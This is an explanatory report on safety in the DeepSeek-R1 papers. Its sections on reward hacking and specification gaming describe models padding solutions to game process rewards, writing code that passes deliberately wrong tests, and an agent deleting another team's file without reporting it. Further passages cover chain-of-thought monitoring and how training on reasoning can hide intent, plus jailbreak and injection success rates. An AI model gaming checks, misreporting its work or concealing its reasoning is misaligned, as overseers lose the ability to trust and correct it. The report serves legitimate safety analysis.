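# What the original DeepSeek-R1 report said about safety, reward hacking and harmlessness

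## The January 2025 report and its few passages on safety

DeepSeek-R1 is a large language model that DeepSeek, an AI company in Hangzhou, China, released on 20 January 2025. Like OpenAI's earlier model o1, R1 writes out a long stretch of reasoning before it answers. It is strongest on problems whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics and competitive programming. In its release note, DeepSeek (2025) described R1's performance as on par with o1's. DeepSeek released R1 together with a sibling model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, and six smaller distilled models, trained to imitate R1's outputs.

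DeepSeek published the weights of all eight models, the numbers that make up a trained network. Anyone who has them can run the model on their own machines, alter it and share it without going through DeepSeek. R1's licence, the MIT License, allows all of this, including for commercial use. By September 2025, people had downloaded R1 10.9 million times from Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*.

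DeepSeek-AI released a technical report, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), with the models. Nearly all of its 22 pages are about how to make a model reason. The word "safety" occurs twice, both times in the phrase "safety RL", which DeepSeek never defines.

### The first version and the revised version

Two quite different texts share the same title, and it is easy to quote the wrong one. DeepSeek put the report on GitHub with the release, and two days later, on 22 January 2025, posted it on the preprint server arXiv (the arXiv text is the "first version" here). A peer-reviewed paper followed in *Nature* on 17 September 2025. On 4 January 2026, DeepSeek replaced the arXiv text with a rewritten one (the "revised version").

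Safety is one of the areas where the two versions differ most. Scientific American reported that DeepSeek's team added detail on the training data and on safety in response to the *Nature* referees' comments. The supplement to the *Nature* paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), has two sections that the first version lacks, one on reward hacking and one called "DeepSeek-R1 Safety Report". The safety section takes up about eleven pages, half the length of the entire first version. Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, one of the referees, welcomed the review as a precedent, arguing that without this kind of disclosure it is very hard to judge whether such systems pose risks.

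The plain arXiv address now opens the revised version, so a reader who follows an old link will find an ethics statement and a summary of safety tests that did not exist at release. Some of the results also differ. On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for American high-school students, R1-Zero scores 71.0% in the first version and 77.9% in the revised one. The section numbers have changed too, and this report uses those of the first version below.

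### Reinforcement learning and its rewards

Both R1 and R1-Zero start from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a 671-billion-parameter network that had learned to continue text but not yet to behave as an assistant. Developers turn a base model like this into a product through post-training, which has two main methods. In supervised fine-tuning, they give the model worked examples and train it to reproduce them. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model produces its own answers and receives a score for each, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

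DeepSeek's RL method, Group Relative Policy Optimization, samples a group of answers to the same question and compares each score with the rest of the group. If the scores are r₁ to r_G, then answer i gets an "advantage" of

A_i = (r_i − mean of the scores) / (standard deviation of the scores)

Suppose the model tries a problem sixteen times, succeeds four times, and scores 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The update makes the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. A cap limits how much an update can gain from changing an answer's probability, and a penalty discourages drift from a reference copy of the model.

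Only an answer's score counts in this formula, so the training does not directly encourage or discourage anything the score leaves out. Most of what one can say about safety in an RL pipeline is therefore about where the scores come from.

DeepSeek used two sources of reward. A rule-based reward comes from a fixed check, in which a program compares the final answer to a mathematics problem with the known answer or runs the model's code against test cases. A neural reward model is a second trained network that reads an answer and scores it. It can score essays or advice, for which no fixed check exists, but its scores are only as good as its training. A model under RL may find poor answers that the reward model scores highly. This is one form of reward hacking, which means earning a high score by exploiting flaws in the scoring. Neural reward models can be outcome models, which score the finished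 answer, or process models, which score the steps leading to it.

Those steps make up the chain of thought, the reasoning text that a model writes before its final answer. R1's can run to thousands of words. Users of an open-weight model can read the whole chain of thought, so harmful material can reach them there as well as in the answer.

### R1-Zero

The R1-Zero experiment made the report famous. DeepSeek applied RL directly to the base model, without first training it on worked examples. The reward was entirely rule-based, with one part for a correct answer and another for placing the reasoning between the required markers. DeepSeek deliberately gave no instruction on how to reason because it wanted to see how the model would do so on its own.

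During training, the model's reasoning grew longer, with its average response on the training questions going from hundreds of tokens (word fragments) to thousands. It also began to go back over its earlier steps and try other approaches. Its accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 71.0%, or 86.7% when DeepSeek took a majority vote over many attempts.

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero using only RL on reasoning problems. *DeepSeek-R1* describes no harmlessness training for it, meaning training to keep a model's output from containing or assisting with harmful content. The drawbacks it lists for R1-Zero are poor readability and language mixing. It doesn't discuss how R1-Zero responds to dangerous requests, although DeepSeek released the model's weights to the public along with R1's. R1-Zero may refuse some such requests, because a base model can pick up some habit of refusing from the text it learned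 from, but the first version of the report gives no data on this.

### The four stages of R1

R1 itself went through a longer process, which DeepSeek designed to keep R1-Zero's reasoning and make the result pleasant to use.

R1's training began with a "cold start", in which DeepSeek fine-tuned the base model on a small set of worked examples, numbering in the thousands. Each had a long chain of thought followed by a summary. Researchers gathered the examples by prompting models for detailed, self-checking answers and by taking readable outputs from R1-Zero, and human annotators cleaned up the results. DeepSeek said it did this for a stable start to RL, better readability and better performance.

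The next stage was RL on reasoning tasks in coding, mathematics, science and logic. It used the R1-Zero recipe with an added reward for language consistency, equal to the share of words in the chain of thought that are in the target language. DeepSeek reported that this reward slightly lowered performance, but kept it because people prefer reasoning they can read. This shows that DeepSeek was willing to give up a little capability for something other than correct answers.

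For the third stage, DeepSeek went back to the base model and fine-tuned it for two passes over about 800,000 samples. Roughly 600,000 were reasoning samples. The model from the previous stage generated several responses per problem, and DeepSeek kept the correct ones, discarding chains of thought that mixed languages or were otherwise hard to read. The remaining 200,000 or so covered writing, factual questions, translation and "self-cognition" (questions about the model itself). For these, DeepSeek reused part of the fine-tuning data from DeepSeek-V3, its earlier chat model. The reused data may have provided some safety training if it included examples of refusing harmful requests, but DeepSeek does not say that it did.

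Training explicitly addresses safety only in the fourth and last stage, a second round of RL on all kinds of prompts. DeepSeek kept rule-based rewards for mathematics, code and logic, and added neural reward models for everything else, with the stated aim of making the model more helpful and harmless while further refining its reasoning. This stage, or at least the part that rewards harmlessness, appears to be what the report later calls "safety RL".

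The distilled models did not go through the RL stage that trained R1 for harmlessness. DeepSeek made them by fine-tuning existing open models from the Qwen and Llama families on the same 800,000 samples, which it had collected before that stage began, and applied no RL afterwards. DeepSeek's only comment on omitting RL is that adding it could substantially raise performance and that it was leaving this work to the research community.

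The first version describes harmlessness training for only one of the eight models that DeepSeek released. The distilled models may have kept some cautious behavior from their original developers' training (one of them started from a version of Llama that Meta had already tuned to follow instructions), but the first version does not report how much of it remained after fine-tuning.

### The four passages

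Everything in the first version that bears on safety sits in four places:

- **Section 2.2.2**, on rewards, has one sentence explaining why DeepSeek did not use neural reward models for R1-Zero. The reasons are the danger of reward hacking and the cost and complication of retraining the reward model.
- **Section 2.3.4**, on the final RL stage, is a single paragraph in which DeepSeek names harmlessness as a goal and says which parts of a response it evaluated for it.
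- **Section 3.1**, on results, has two sentences attributing a low score on Chinese SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions in Chinese, to refusals that followed safety RL.
- **Section 4.2**, on unsuccessful attempts, returns to reward hacking as one of three reasons why process reward models did not work out.

Put end to end, the relevant sentences come to about two hundred words. (The introduction also remarks that post-training can align models with "social values", but that is a comment on the field in general and not on R1.)

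Even two hundred words is a generous count, because the passages in 2.2.2 and 4.2 are about reward hacking, not harm to anyone. Safety researchers care a great deal about reward hacking, but DeepSeek raises it as an engineering problem that makes one way of training a reasoning model unreliable and expensive. DeepSeek discusses what R1 will or will not say to a user only in the paragraph in 2.3.4, which describes an intention, and in two sentences in 3.1, which report a side effect.

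### What the first version leaves out

The main results table compares R1 with DeepSeek-V3, two OpenAI o1 models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. None of its 21 rows measures harmful output, so it doesn't show whether the harmlessness training worked. Ten rows are English-language tests of knowledge, reading, instruction-following and open-ended writing, five are coding measures, three are mathematics tests, and three are Chinese-language tests. The closest to a safety measure is Chinese SimpleQA, but only because the safety training lowered R1's score on it.

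The text does not make up for what the table lacks. DeepSeek reports no red-teaming, in which people deliberately attack a model to see what harmful output they can get from it. It also reports no tests of dangerous capabilities, such as whether the model gives real help to someone planning a cyberattack or making a weapon, and it does not discuss misuse.

The first version of *DeepSeek-R1* presents the release of the weights only as a benefit to researchers and industry. Leaving out the risks is perhaps the oddest of these gaps. A company that offers a model only through its own website can add filters, watch for abuse and withdraw the model if something goes wrong. Once the weights are public, it can do none of this for the copies other people hold, and those people can retrain the model to drop its refusals. The revised version of the paper acknowledges that further fine-tuning of a public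 model could undo its safety protections.

DeepSeek may have run safety tests before January 2025 and left them out of a paper about a training method, but readers could not tell from the report. DeepSeek also gave no sign that it considered safety unfinished work. The first version closes with four directions for future research on R1, none of which is safety. DeepSeek planned to improve general abilities such as function calling and role-play, stop the model from mixing languages, address its sensitivity to the wording of prompts, and do more RL on software engineering.

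## Reward hacking and the choice of rule-based rewards

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero with two rule-based rewards, which *DeepSeek-R1* calls the accuracy reward (for a correct answer) and the format reward (for marking off the reasoning). On mathematics problems, the model must put its final answer in a set form, such as inside a box, so that a program can find it.

The revised version of *DeepSeek-R1* adds that the two rewards carry equal weight, and that a mathematics answer scores 1 if it matches the reference answer and 0 if it doesn't. The training questions included about 26,000 in mathematics, 17,000 in coding, 22,000 multiple-choice questions in science and 15,000 logic problems. Relying on fixed checks limited which problems DeepSeek could use. It left out mathematical proofs because it is hard to determine whether a proof is correct.

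Neither reward depends on whether the reasoning is sound. A random guess on a four-option science question earns the full accuracy reward a quarter of the time.

### DeepSeek's reasons

The first version gives three reasons for not using a neural reward model in R1-Zero: it "may suffer from reward hacking" in large-scale RL, retraining it takes extra computing resources, and it complicates the training pipeline. The last two reasons follow partly from the first, since a standard remedy for an exploited reward model is to collect new judgments and retrain it.

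In Section 4.2, on unsuccessful attempts, DeepSeek makes a much stronger claim, that a model-based process reward "inevitably leads to reward hacking". It also objects that a single step is hard to define in general reasoning, and that a step's correctness is hard to judge because automatic labelling may be poor and human labelling does not scale. But DeepSeek opens the section by saying that its failures do not show that the approaches it tried cannot produce good reasoning models. It also grants that process reward models are good at ranking finished answers and guiding a search.

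The first version offers no data for either claim. It has no training curve, no example of a hacked answer and no comparison run with a neural reward model. DeepSeek writes "we find" when describing the hacking in R1-Zero's case, which suggests that its researchers had seen it happen.

DeepSeek chose fixed checks because it expected them to produce a better reasoner, and it makes no claim that they produce a safer one.

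### How a scoring error spreads

The GRPO formula shows why a flawed scorer is a serious problem. In the earlier example, each of the four successful answers out of sixteen had an advantage of about +1.73. If the scorer passed one of those four by mistake, that answer still has an advantage of about +1.73, so training reinforces it as strongly as the three good ones.

The effect is larger on hard problems. If a share p of the answers score 1 and the rest score 0, each answer that scores 1 has an advantage of √((1 − p)/p). Suppose the model cannot solve a problem, but one of its sixteen attempts scores 1 by accidentally exploiting a flaw in the scoring. That attempt gets an advantage of √15, or about 3.87, which is more than twice what each correct answer gets when four of the sixteen are correct.

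Neural reward models have a further weakness because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which removes the scale of the scores. If a reward model gives fifteen answers 0.70 and the last one 0.72, the last answer also gets an advantage of +3.87, even if the difference is pure noise. A fixed check gives sixteen wrong answers the same accuracy score, which leaves nothing to reinforce, but a neural reward model will nearly always score them slightly differently, and GRPO will amplify those differences.

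### The study DeepSeek cites

DeepSeek cites *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) for its claim that reward hacking is inevitable. Gao and his colleagues measured what happens when a language model trains against an imperfect reward model. Doing this with people would take an enormous number of human judgments, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always preferring the one it scored higher, and the researchers used these labels to train smaller "proxy" reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against a proxy and tracked how the gold model scored its answers, treating that score as the true reward.

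At first both scores rose. Later the proxy score went on rising while the gold score fell. For RL, Gao and colleagues found that the gold score follows

R(d) = d(a − b log d)

where d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the trained model's answers have moved from those of the model it started as. The constants a and b depend on the set-up. Roughly speaking, a is the initial rate of improvement and b is how quickly the proxy stops being a good guide.

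The true reward peaks where its slope, a − b log d − b, is zero, which is at d = e^(a/b − 1). With illustrative values of a = 1 and b = 0.4, the true reward is 1.0 at d = 1 and peaks at about 1.8 near d = 4.5. It falls to about 1.3 by d = 8 and returns to its pre-training level of zero near d = 12. A developer who watched only the proxy score would see steady improvement throughout.

Larger proxy reward models had a smaller b. Lowering b from 0.4 to 0.3 in the illustration moves the peak to about d = 10.3, so a better reward model allows much more training before the true reward starts to fall, though it still falls eventually.

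GRPO includes a penalty on drifting from a reference model, but this may not prevent reward hacking. Gao and colleagues found that such a penalty only worked like stopping early. It did not improve the true reward at a given distance from the starting model, though they warned that this result could be sensitive to their settings. DeepSeek's penalty also slowed the drift without tying the model to its starting point. According to the revised version, R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps, and DeepSeek replaced the reference model with the latest model every 400 steps. A run like that would give the model many opportunities to exploit errors in a neural reward model.

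The same paper helps explain why DeepSeek lists retraining as a drawback. Under some simplifying assumptions, training a fresh reward model at k evenly spaced points adds b·d·log k to the true reward. In the illustration, four rounds would move the peak from about d = 4.5 to about d = 18. Retraining is therefore a remedy, but each round needs new judgments and another reward model.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons. They found that the achievable gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence the developer allows. Once K passes log M, further optimisation brings no more gain and risks harm. Doubling the useful K therefore takes roughly the square of the data, for instance 10 billion comparisons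 instead of 100,000. They picked or reweighted sampled answers instead of running RL, so the figures may not carry over to GRPO, but the result favours DeepSeek's view that reward models are a poor fit for very long training.

This evidence does not show that reward hacking is inevitable as soon as a developer uses a reward model. Gao and colleagues' curve rises before it falls, so a developer who stops near the peak keeps the gain. They also tested reward models that score whole responses, whereas DeepSeek cites their work as an argument against models that score individual steps.

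### Evidence on step-level rewards

A closer test of DeepSeek's claim appeared three months before the report. In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) used a fixed check, either alone or with a neural reward model, to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics. (The two Gaos are different people.) The table gives the model's accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems.

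| Reward used in training | Accuracy on MATH |
|---|---|
| None (before RL) | 24.90% |
| Fixed check alone | 30.58% |
| Fixed check and outcome reward model | 30.57% |
| Fixed check and process reward model | 11.16% |
| Fixed check and bounded process reward | 31.44% |

With the plain process reward model, accuracy fell to less than half its starting level after one pass through the training data, and later fell further. The reward model gave a positive score to each acceptable step, so a solution with more steps collected more reward. The language model learned to pad its solutions with correct steps that did nothing to solve the problem, and later with meaningless ones, which is the kind of reward hacking DeepSeek warned of.

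But Gao, Xu and colleagues also fixed it, by limiting the total reward a solution could receive. One of their two changes subtracts a threshold from every step's score and caps the result at zero, so an extra step can lower the total reward but never raise it. The other gives each step the difference between its own score and the next step's. These differences add up to the first step's score, however long the solution is, because the middle terms cancel. With both changes, the model did slightly better than with the fixed check alone.

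"Inevitably" was too strong, because the hacking came from a particular way of adding up the rewards and stopped when the researchers changed that method. But DeepSeek may well have been right that process rewards were not worth the trouble at its scale. The gain was under one percentage point on small models, and DeepSeek was training a network hundreds of times larger for much longer.

The outcome reward model caused no visible hacking, but it did not help either. Gao, Xu and colleagues suggest that an estimate of whether an answer is right adds nothing when a program can check it. This points to a simpler argument for DeepSeek's choice of rule-based rewards, which does not appear in the first version.

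### Neural scorers in R1

DeepSeek could avoid neural scorers in R1-Zero because it trained that model only on questions with checkable answers. R1 was meant to be a general assistant, and DeepSeek used neural scorers at two points in training it.

When DeepSeek collected reasoning samples for fine-tuning, it included some problems that its rules could not score. For these, it used DeepSeek-V3 to judge the model's answer against a reference answer. This is less risky than RL, because DeepSeek used the judge to select samples and did not train the model against it for thousands of steps. However, an answer wrongly accepted by the judge could still end up in the training data for both R1 and the distilled models.

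In R1's last RL stage, neural reward models scored responses to all the general prompts. The first version of the paper warns strongly about reward hacking elsewhere but doesn't mention it here. This leaves unclear why a method considered too risky for mathematics was acceptable for everything else.

The revised version of *DeepSeek-R1* reports that the last RL stage ran for 1,700 steps and used preference-based rewards only in the final 400, because DeepSeek had found that more steps with them could lead to reward hacking. Gao and colleagues' curve suggests a similar approach, which is to train against the reward model for a while and then stop.

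DeepSeek also took some care over the helpfulness reward model itself. It had DeepSeek-V3 compare pairs of answers four times each, with the order randomised, and kept only pairs with a clear difference. It also made sure that the preferred and rejected answers were of comparable length overall, so that the reward model would not simply learn to favour long answers. This left 66,000 pairs for training. (A separate model scored safety, which the next section covers.)

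The revised version also includes the first data DeepSeek published on reward hacking, a figure from training with the helpfulness reward model. As training proceeds, the reward rises while performance on Codeforces, a competitive programming site, falls. According to DeepSeek, the model was learning to exploit biases in the reward model, and this weakened its complex reasoning.

That is plausible, but the figure is weaker evidence than Gao and colleagues' curves, because their gold score measured what the proxy was meant to measure, while Codeforces does not measure helpfulness. The figure would look the same if the model had become more helpful in conversation and training on that skill had weakened its competitive programming. To show reward hacking directly, DeepSeek would have needed people, or some other independent judge, to find that the highly rewarded answers were not more helpful.

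The released model shows no such decline. Over the whole last RL stage, its Codeforces rating rose from 1,746 to 2,029, and its score on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of open-ended answers, rose from 62.1 to 87.6. Much of the coding gain may have come from the 1,300 steps before the preference rewards were added, and AlpacaEval uses another language model as the judge. Even so, the 400-step limit seems to have prevented the decline.

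The revised version also says more about unsolved problems. It lists reward hacking as an inherent challenge of pure RL and says reliable rewards are hard to build for tasks such as writing. For those tasks DeepSeek relied on supervised data and ran RL for only hundreds of steps.

### Whether fixed checks are safe

Both versions describe rule-based scoring as reliable. This is true in the sense that a fixed check contains no neural network for the model to exploit. But the check only approximates what the developer wants, so a model can pass it without meeting the developer's goal. For example, code can pass every test without solving the task if the tests are incomplete or wrong.

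The revised version says that the programming sites Codeforces and AtCoder do not publish their test cases, so DeepSeek had an earlier model, DeepSeek-V2.5, write programs to generate tests for more than 7,600 problems from the two sites. DeepSeek discarded tests that known correct solutions failed, and selected tests that exposed the faults in known incorrect ones. This procedure is sensible, but the tests could still miss kinds of error that none of the collected solutions contained. Neither version reports a check for whether R1-Zero or R1 had learned to exploit the rule-based rewards.

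Later evidence suggests that this was worth checking. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) built eight settings in which a model can score well by doing something its users would not want. In one type of coding task, one of the tests expects an incorrect output. The model can say that something is wrong and decline to submit, or it can game the task by writing code that passes all the tests, including the incorrect one.

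Averaged over the eight settings, R1 gamed its tasks 56% more often, in relative terms, than DeepSeek-V3. The researchers made the same comparison for three other pairs of models, and in every pair the model with more RL for reasoning gamed its tasks more often, by between 32% and 170%. Across the pairs, the average increase was 301% in coding settings and 43% elsewhere. All these models had trained with fixed checks on mathematics and code, so one would expect this pattern if models learn to game tasks from flawed checks.

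R1 and V3 differ in more than rule-based RL, however. DeepSeek trained R1 from V3's base model rather than V3 itself, and R1's training also included fine-tuning and neural reward models. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues also note that the models without reasoning training sometimes could not get far enough in a complicated task to game it, so part of the gap may reflect ability rather than inclination. The general conclusion is more convincing than the figure for R1 alone because the results were consistent across four pairs of models from different developers.

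Earlier evidence that reasoning models exploit fixed rules was narrower. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Bondarenko and colleagues that found this behaviour in chess, but they describe it as a single toy setting. They also note that other researchers have found that rewarding exploits can make a model more likely to sabotage code or deceive in unrelated tasks. Reward hacking is therefore a safety problem for DeepSeek as well as an engineering one, and fixed checks do not eliminate it.

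The problem was still common at the end of 2026, but its frequency varied widely between agents. In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. According to Faisal's *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (2026), the test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

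Across 20 models, the cheating rate ranged from 0.8% of runs for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Two of Google's newer models, Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 4 Hydrogen, cheated in 8.0% and 18.6% of runs. Gray Swan tests finished products, so it cannot separate the effect of rule-based rewards from the effect of the rest of a model's training. But such large differences between capable models suggest that how often a model cheats depends heavily on what its developer does about it.

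## Harmlessness training and the lower Chinese SimpleQA score

Section 2.3.4 of *DeepSeek-R1*, a single paragraph, describes how DeepSeek trained R1 to be harmless. DeepSeek scored helpfulness only on the summary that follows the chain of thought, but it scored harmlessness on the entire response, including the reasoning, to catch any "risks, biases, or harmful content."

DeepSeek made the helpfulness check narrower to interfere as little as possible with the model's reasoning. Scoring the reasoning for harmlessness is bound to interfere with it. DeepSeek presumably thought this exception was worth making, but it doesn't discuss the trade-off.

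In the first version, DeepSeek doesn't define harm, give the number of prompts or the length of the training, or report whether harmful output fell. It says only that it built on the DeepSeek-V3 data pipeline and used a similar mix of preference pairs and prompts.

### The safety reward model

The revised version of *DeepSeek-R1* fills some of these gaps. DeepSeek trained a safety reward model on 106,000 prompts with model-written responses, which annotators or software (the paper doesn't specify which) had labelled safe or unsafe under "predefined safety guidelines". DeepSeek trained this model to assess responses individually, unlike the helpfulness reward model. The RL data included 12,000 harmlessness questions and 66,000 helpfulness questions.

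Each of these questions belonged to either the safety set or the helpfulness set, and only the matching reward model scored the answers. This could easily encourage refusals, because a flat refusal is about the safest response a model can give, and R1 earned nothing extra for being informative on a safety question. If some of the 12,000 safety questions were merely sensitive, R1 would have been rewarded for refusing those too. Training on the helpfulness questions discouraged refusals, but those questions may not have covered the same subjects.

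The harmlessness training was probably short. DeepSeek included general questions in only the last 400 steps of the final RL stage. It kept most of the settings from the earlier stage, which used 32 questions per step. If that number stayed the same, the 400 steps covered 12,800 questions. Even if all of them were general questions, drawn in proportion to the sizes of the helpfulness and harmlessness sets, only about 2,000 would have concerned harmlessness.

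DeepSeek still has not published the safety guidelines or said whether the labelled responses included chains of thought. It also capped the reward models' training examples at 8,192 tokens, while R1's outputs could reach 32,768 tokens in the earlier RL stage, so the safety model may have scored long reasoning less accurately than short answers.

### Whether to score the reasoning

Scoring the reasoning matters because anyone running R1 can read its chain of thought. If the model works out how to attack a network and then declines to help, the user can still read the method in its reasoning.

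The case against training on the chain of thought is that the reasoning is useful evidence of how a model reached its answer. OpenAI has proposed reading it to catch reward hacking in code that is too long for people to check by hand. In *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), OpenAI also says that monitoring the chain of thought can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone. But a reward model scores only the text, so a model can earn the same harmlessness reward by no longer working towards harmful answers or by no longer writing down the incriminating part. The more a developer trains on the reasoning, the weaker a clean chain of thought becomes as evidence that the model isn't working towards a harmful answer.

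OpenAI made this argument when it announced o1 in September 2024. It hoped to monitor the model's reasoning for signs of problems such as manipulating the user, assuming the reasoning was faithful and legible. For that to work, the model had to be free to express its thoughts unaltered, so OpenAI could not "train any policy compliance or user preferences onto the chain of thought". It also didn't want users to see unaligned reasoning, so it showed them a summary written by the model.

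Some readers found this hard to reconcile with another part of the same announcement, in which OpenAI recommended integrating its behaviour policies into the chain of thought to teach the model human values. The two statements are compatible if OpenAI taught o1 to reason about its policies but did not reward or penalise the content of that reasoning.

OpenAI could leave o1's reasoning out of harmlessness training because it planned to hide that reasoning from users. DeepSeek could not hide R1's reasoning because it was publishing the weights, so its decision to include the reasoning in harmlessness training is easier to defend.

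It is also unclear how much damage this kind of training does. OpenAI later found that graders had accidentally seen the chains of thought in some of its RL training, and presented evidence that this had not made the models harder to monitor. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis and noted that Anthropic had made the same mistake. DeepSeek scored R1's reasoning on purpose, so the effect may have been worse, though it did so for only 400 steps. DeepSeek has published no test of whether the training made R1's reasoning a less reliable guide to its answers.

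### How safe the reasoning turned out to be

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models*, tested whether R1's reasoning was as safe as its answers. They gave R1 and its 70-billion-parameter distilled version four sets of harmful prompts:

- AIR-Bench has 5,694 prompts based on government regulations and company policies.
- The MITRE set has 377 requests for help with cyberattacks.
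- The code interpreter set has 500 attempts to misuse a model that can run code.
- WildGuard has 810 jailbreak prompts, which disguise a request to get past a model's safety training.

GPT-4o judged the reasoning and the final answer separately, using the same instructions. The table gives the percentage it rated safe.

| Test | R1 answer | R1 reasoning | Distilled 70B answer | Distilled 70B reasoning |
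|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench | 51.6 | 48.5 | 46.0 | 40.4 |
| MITRE | 7.4 | 4.8 | 22.3 | 20.2 |
| Code interpreter | 49.6 | 38.9 | 43.2 | 35.0 |
| WildGuard | 33.2 | 18.9 | 28.7 | 15.3 |

The reasoning was less safe in all eight comparisons. DeepSeek later found a similar gap on the HarmBench test, where R1 without its external filter scored 58.0% with the reasoning hidden and 35.0% with it shown.

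Some of these cases are worse than others. When asked how to infiltrate the United Nations' networks, a model listed phishing and compromised suppliers as ways in, then noted that this was illegal and refused. When asked how to get reworded articles past plagiarism checkers, it recognized the problem early and spent its reasoning on legitimate ways to paraphrase. Zhou and colleagues regard the second kind as less serious, so the gap somewhat overstates how much usable harmful information the reasoning contains.

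DeepSeek's harmlessness training did not make R1's reasoning as safe as its answers. It may still have made the reasoning safer than before, but Zhou and colleagues could not test this because they had no copy of R1 from before the last RL stage.

The researchers compared R1's answers with those of DeepSeek-V3. R1 was safer on AIR-Bench (51.6% against 38.8%) but less safe on the MITRE prompts (7.4% against 14.6%) and far less safe with the code interpreter (49.6% against 82.2%). R1's unsafe answers also tended to be more useful to the person asking than V3's. When the models tried to trick a simulated victim by email or chat, R1 scored 3.78 out of 5 for persuasion and V3 scored 2.58.

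### The distilled models

The distilled models missed R1's harmlessness training, but the 70B one started from Llama 3.3, which Meta had already trained to refuse harmful requests. Zhou and colleagues compared the two:

| Test | Llama 3.3, % safe | Distilled 70B, % safe |
|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench | 52.9 | 46.0 |
| MITRE | 27.1 | 22.3 |
| Code interpreter | 70.4 | 43.2 |
| Spear phishing | 4.0 | 0.0 |

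They suggest that fine-tuning on R1's outputs weakened some of Llama's safety training, which fits earlier evidence that even benign fine-tuning can do this. Instructions planted in the input also hijacked the distilled model more often, 39.0% of the time compared with 25.1% for Llama.

Jailbreaks succeeded against the distilled model 74.6% of the time and against Llama 82.1% of the time, so Zhou and colleagues overstate their results when they conclude that the distilled model was less safe in all their tests.

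*Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (2025) reports that, in Chinese, the original Llama 3.3 had the lowest refusal scores of the models tested on questions about discrimination and on questions that violate social values. Its distilled version scored higher, possibly because the fine-tuning data included some of DeepSeek's cautious answers in Chinese. The smallest distilled model, with 1.5 billion parameters, gave the most harmful responses in both areas.

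Distillation seems to have weakened safety on most English tests, especially those involving code, without removing it everywhere. DeepSeek reported only mathematics, science and coding scores for these models, so people who downloaded them in January 2025 had no warning of this.

### What Chinese SimpleQA measures

The only effect of safety training that DeepSeek reported in the first version of its R1 report was a lower score on Chinese SimpleQA, a test of general knowledge. *Chinese SimpleQA* (He, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes the test as a set of 3,000 short factual questions in Chinese, modelled on OpenAI's English SimpleQA. They cover 99 subtopics in six areas: Chinese culture, humanities, engineering and applied science, life and art, society, and natural science. Each question has a single answer that does not change over time. The researchers dropped any question that four strong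 models all got right, so the test is fairly hard.

A grading model marks each response correct, incorrect or not attempted. A refusal counts as not attempted because it neither gives the reference answer nor contradicts it. DeepSeek's table shows only the share marked correct, so a refusal lowers a model's score as much as a wrong answer does.

The percentage of correct answers doesn't show how many questions a model left unattempted. In He and colleagues' results, GPT-4o answered 59.3% of the questions correctly and Claude 3.5 Sonnet only 46.2%, but Claude left 27.4% unattempted, compared with 1.4% for GPT-4o. On the questions each model attempted, Claude was right 63.6% of the time and GPT-4o 60.1%. DeepSeek could have shown how often R1 refused by publishing the same breakdown.

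### Testing the "over 70%" claim

The first version of *DeepSeek-R1* reports Chinese SimpleQA scores of 68.0% for V3 and 63.7% for R1. DeepSeek says R1 scored lower mainly because it refused some questions after safety RL, and that R1 could score over 70% without safety RL.

That is a loss of more than 6.3 percentage points, or 189 of the 3,000 questions. R1 must have refused more questions than that, since it would have got some of the refused questions wrong anyway. If it would have answered 70% of them correctly, a loss of 189 correct answers means 270 refusals, or 9% of the test.

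DeepSeek does not say whether it trained a version of R1 without safety RL or simply estimated the figure. The revised version of *DeepSeek-R1* allows a partial check, because it gives scores for each stage of training:

| Checkpoint | Chinese SimpleQA | English SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 66.4 | 30.3 |
| R1 after the cold start | 58.8 | 17.8 |
| R1 after the first RL stage | 64.2 | 28.2 |
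| R1 after the second fine-tuning | 66.9 | 24.9 |
| Final R1 | 63.7 | 30.1 |

No checkpoint reaches 70%. The score was 66.9% just before the last RL stage, and the recorded drop over that stage was 3.2 points, or 96 questions. For DeepSeek's claim to hold, the other training in that stage must have raised the Chinese score by more than 3 points while safety RL lowered it.

The report's claim that R1 could have scored over 70% without safety RL is plausible, though a handful of scores can't prove it. The English score rose by 5.2 points in the final RL stage, and an equal rise in Chinese would have given 72.1%. But in the first RL stage, the Chinese score rose only about half as much as the English one, and at that ratio R1 would have reached 69.6%. In the second fine-tuning, the two scores moved in opposite directions.

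Chinese SimpleQA was the only one of the 21 measures in DeepSeek's stage table that dropped substantially in the last stage. Eighteen improved, and two fell by 0.2 points. Post-training often lowers factual scores for other reasons, as He and colleagues found when they compared base models with their finished versions, but that would not explain why the English SimpleQA score went up.

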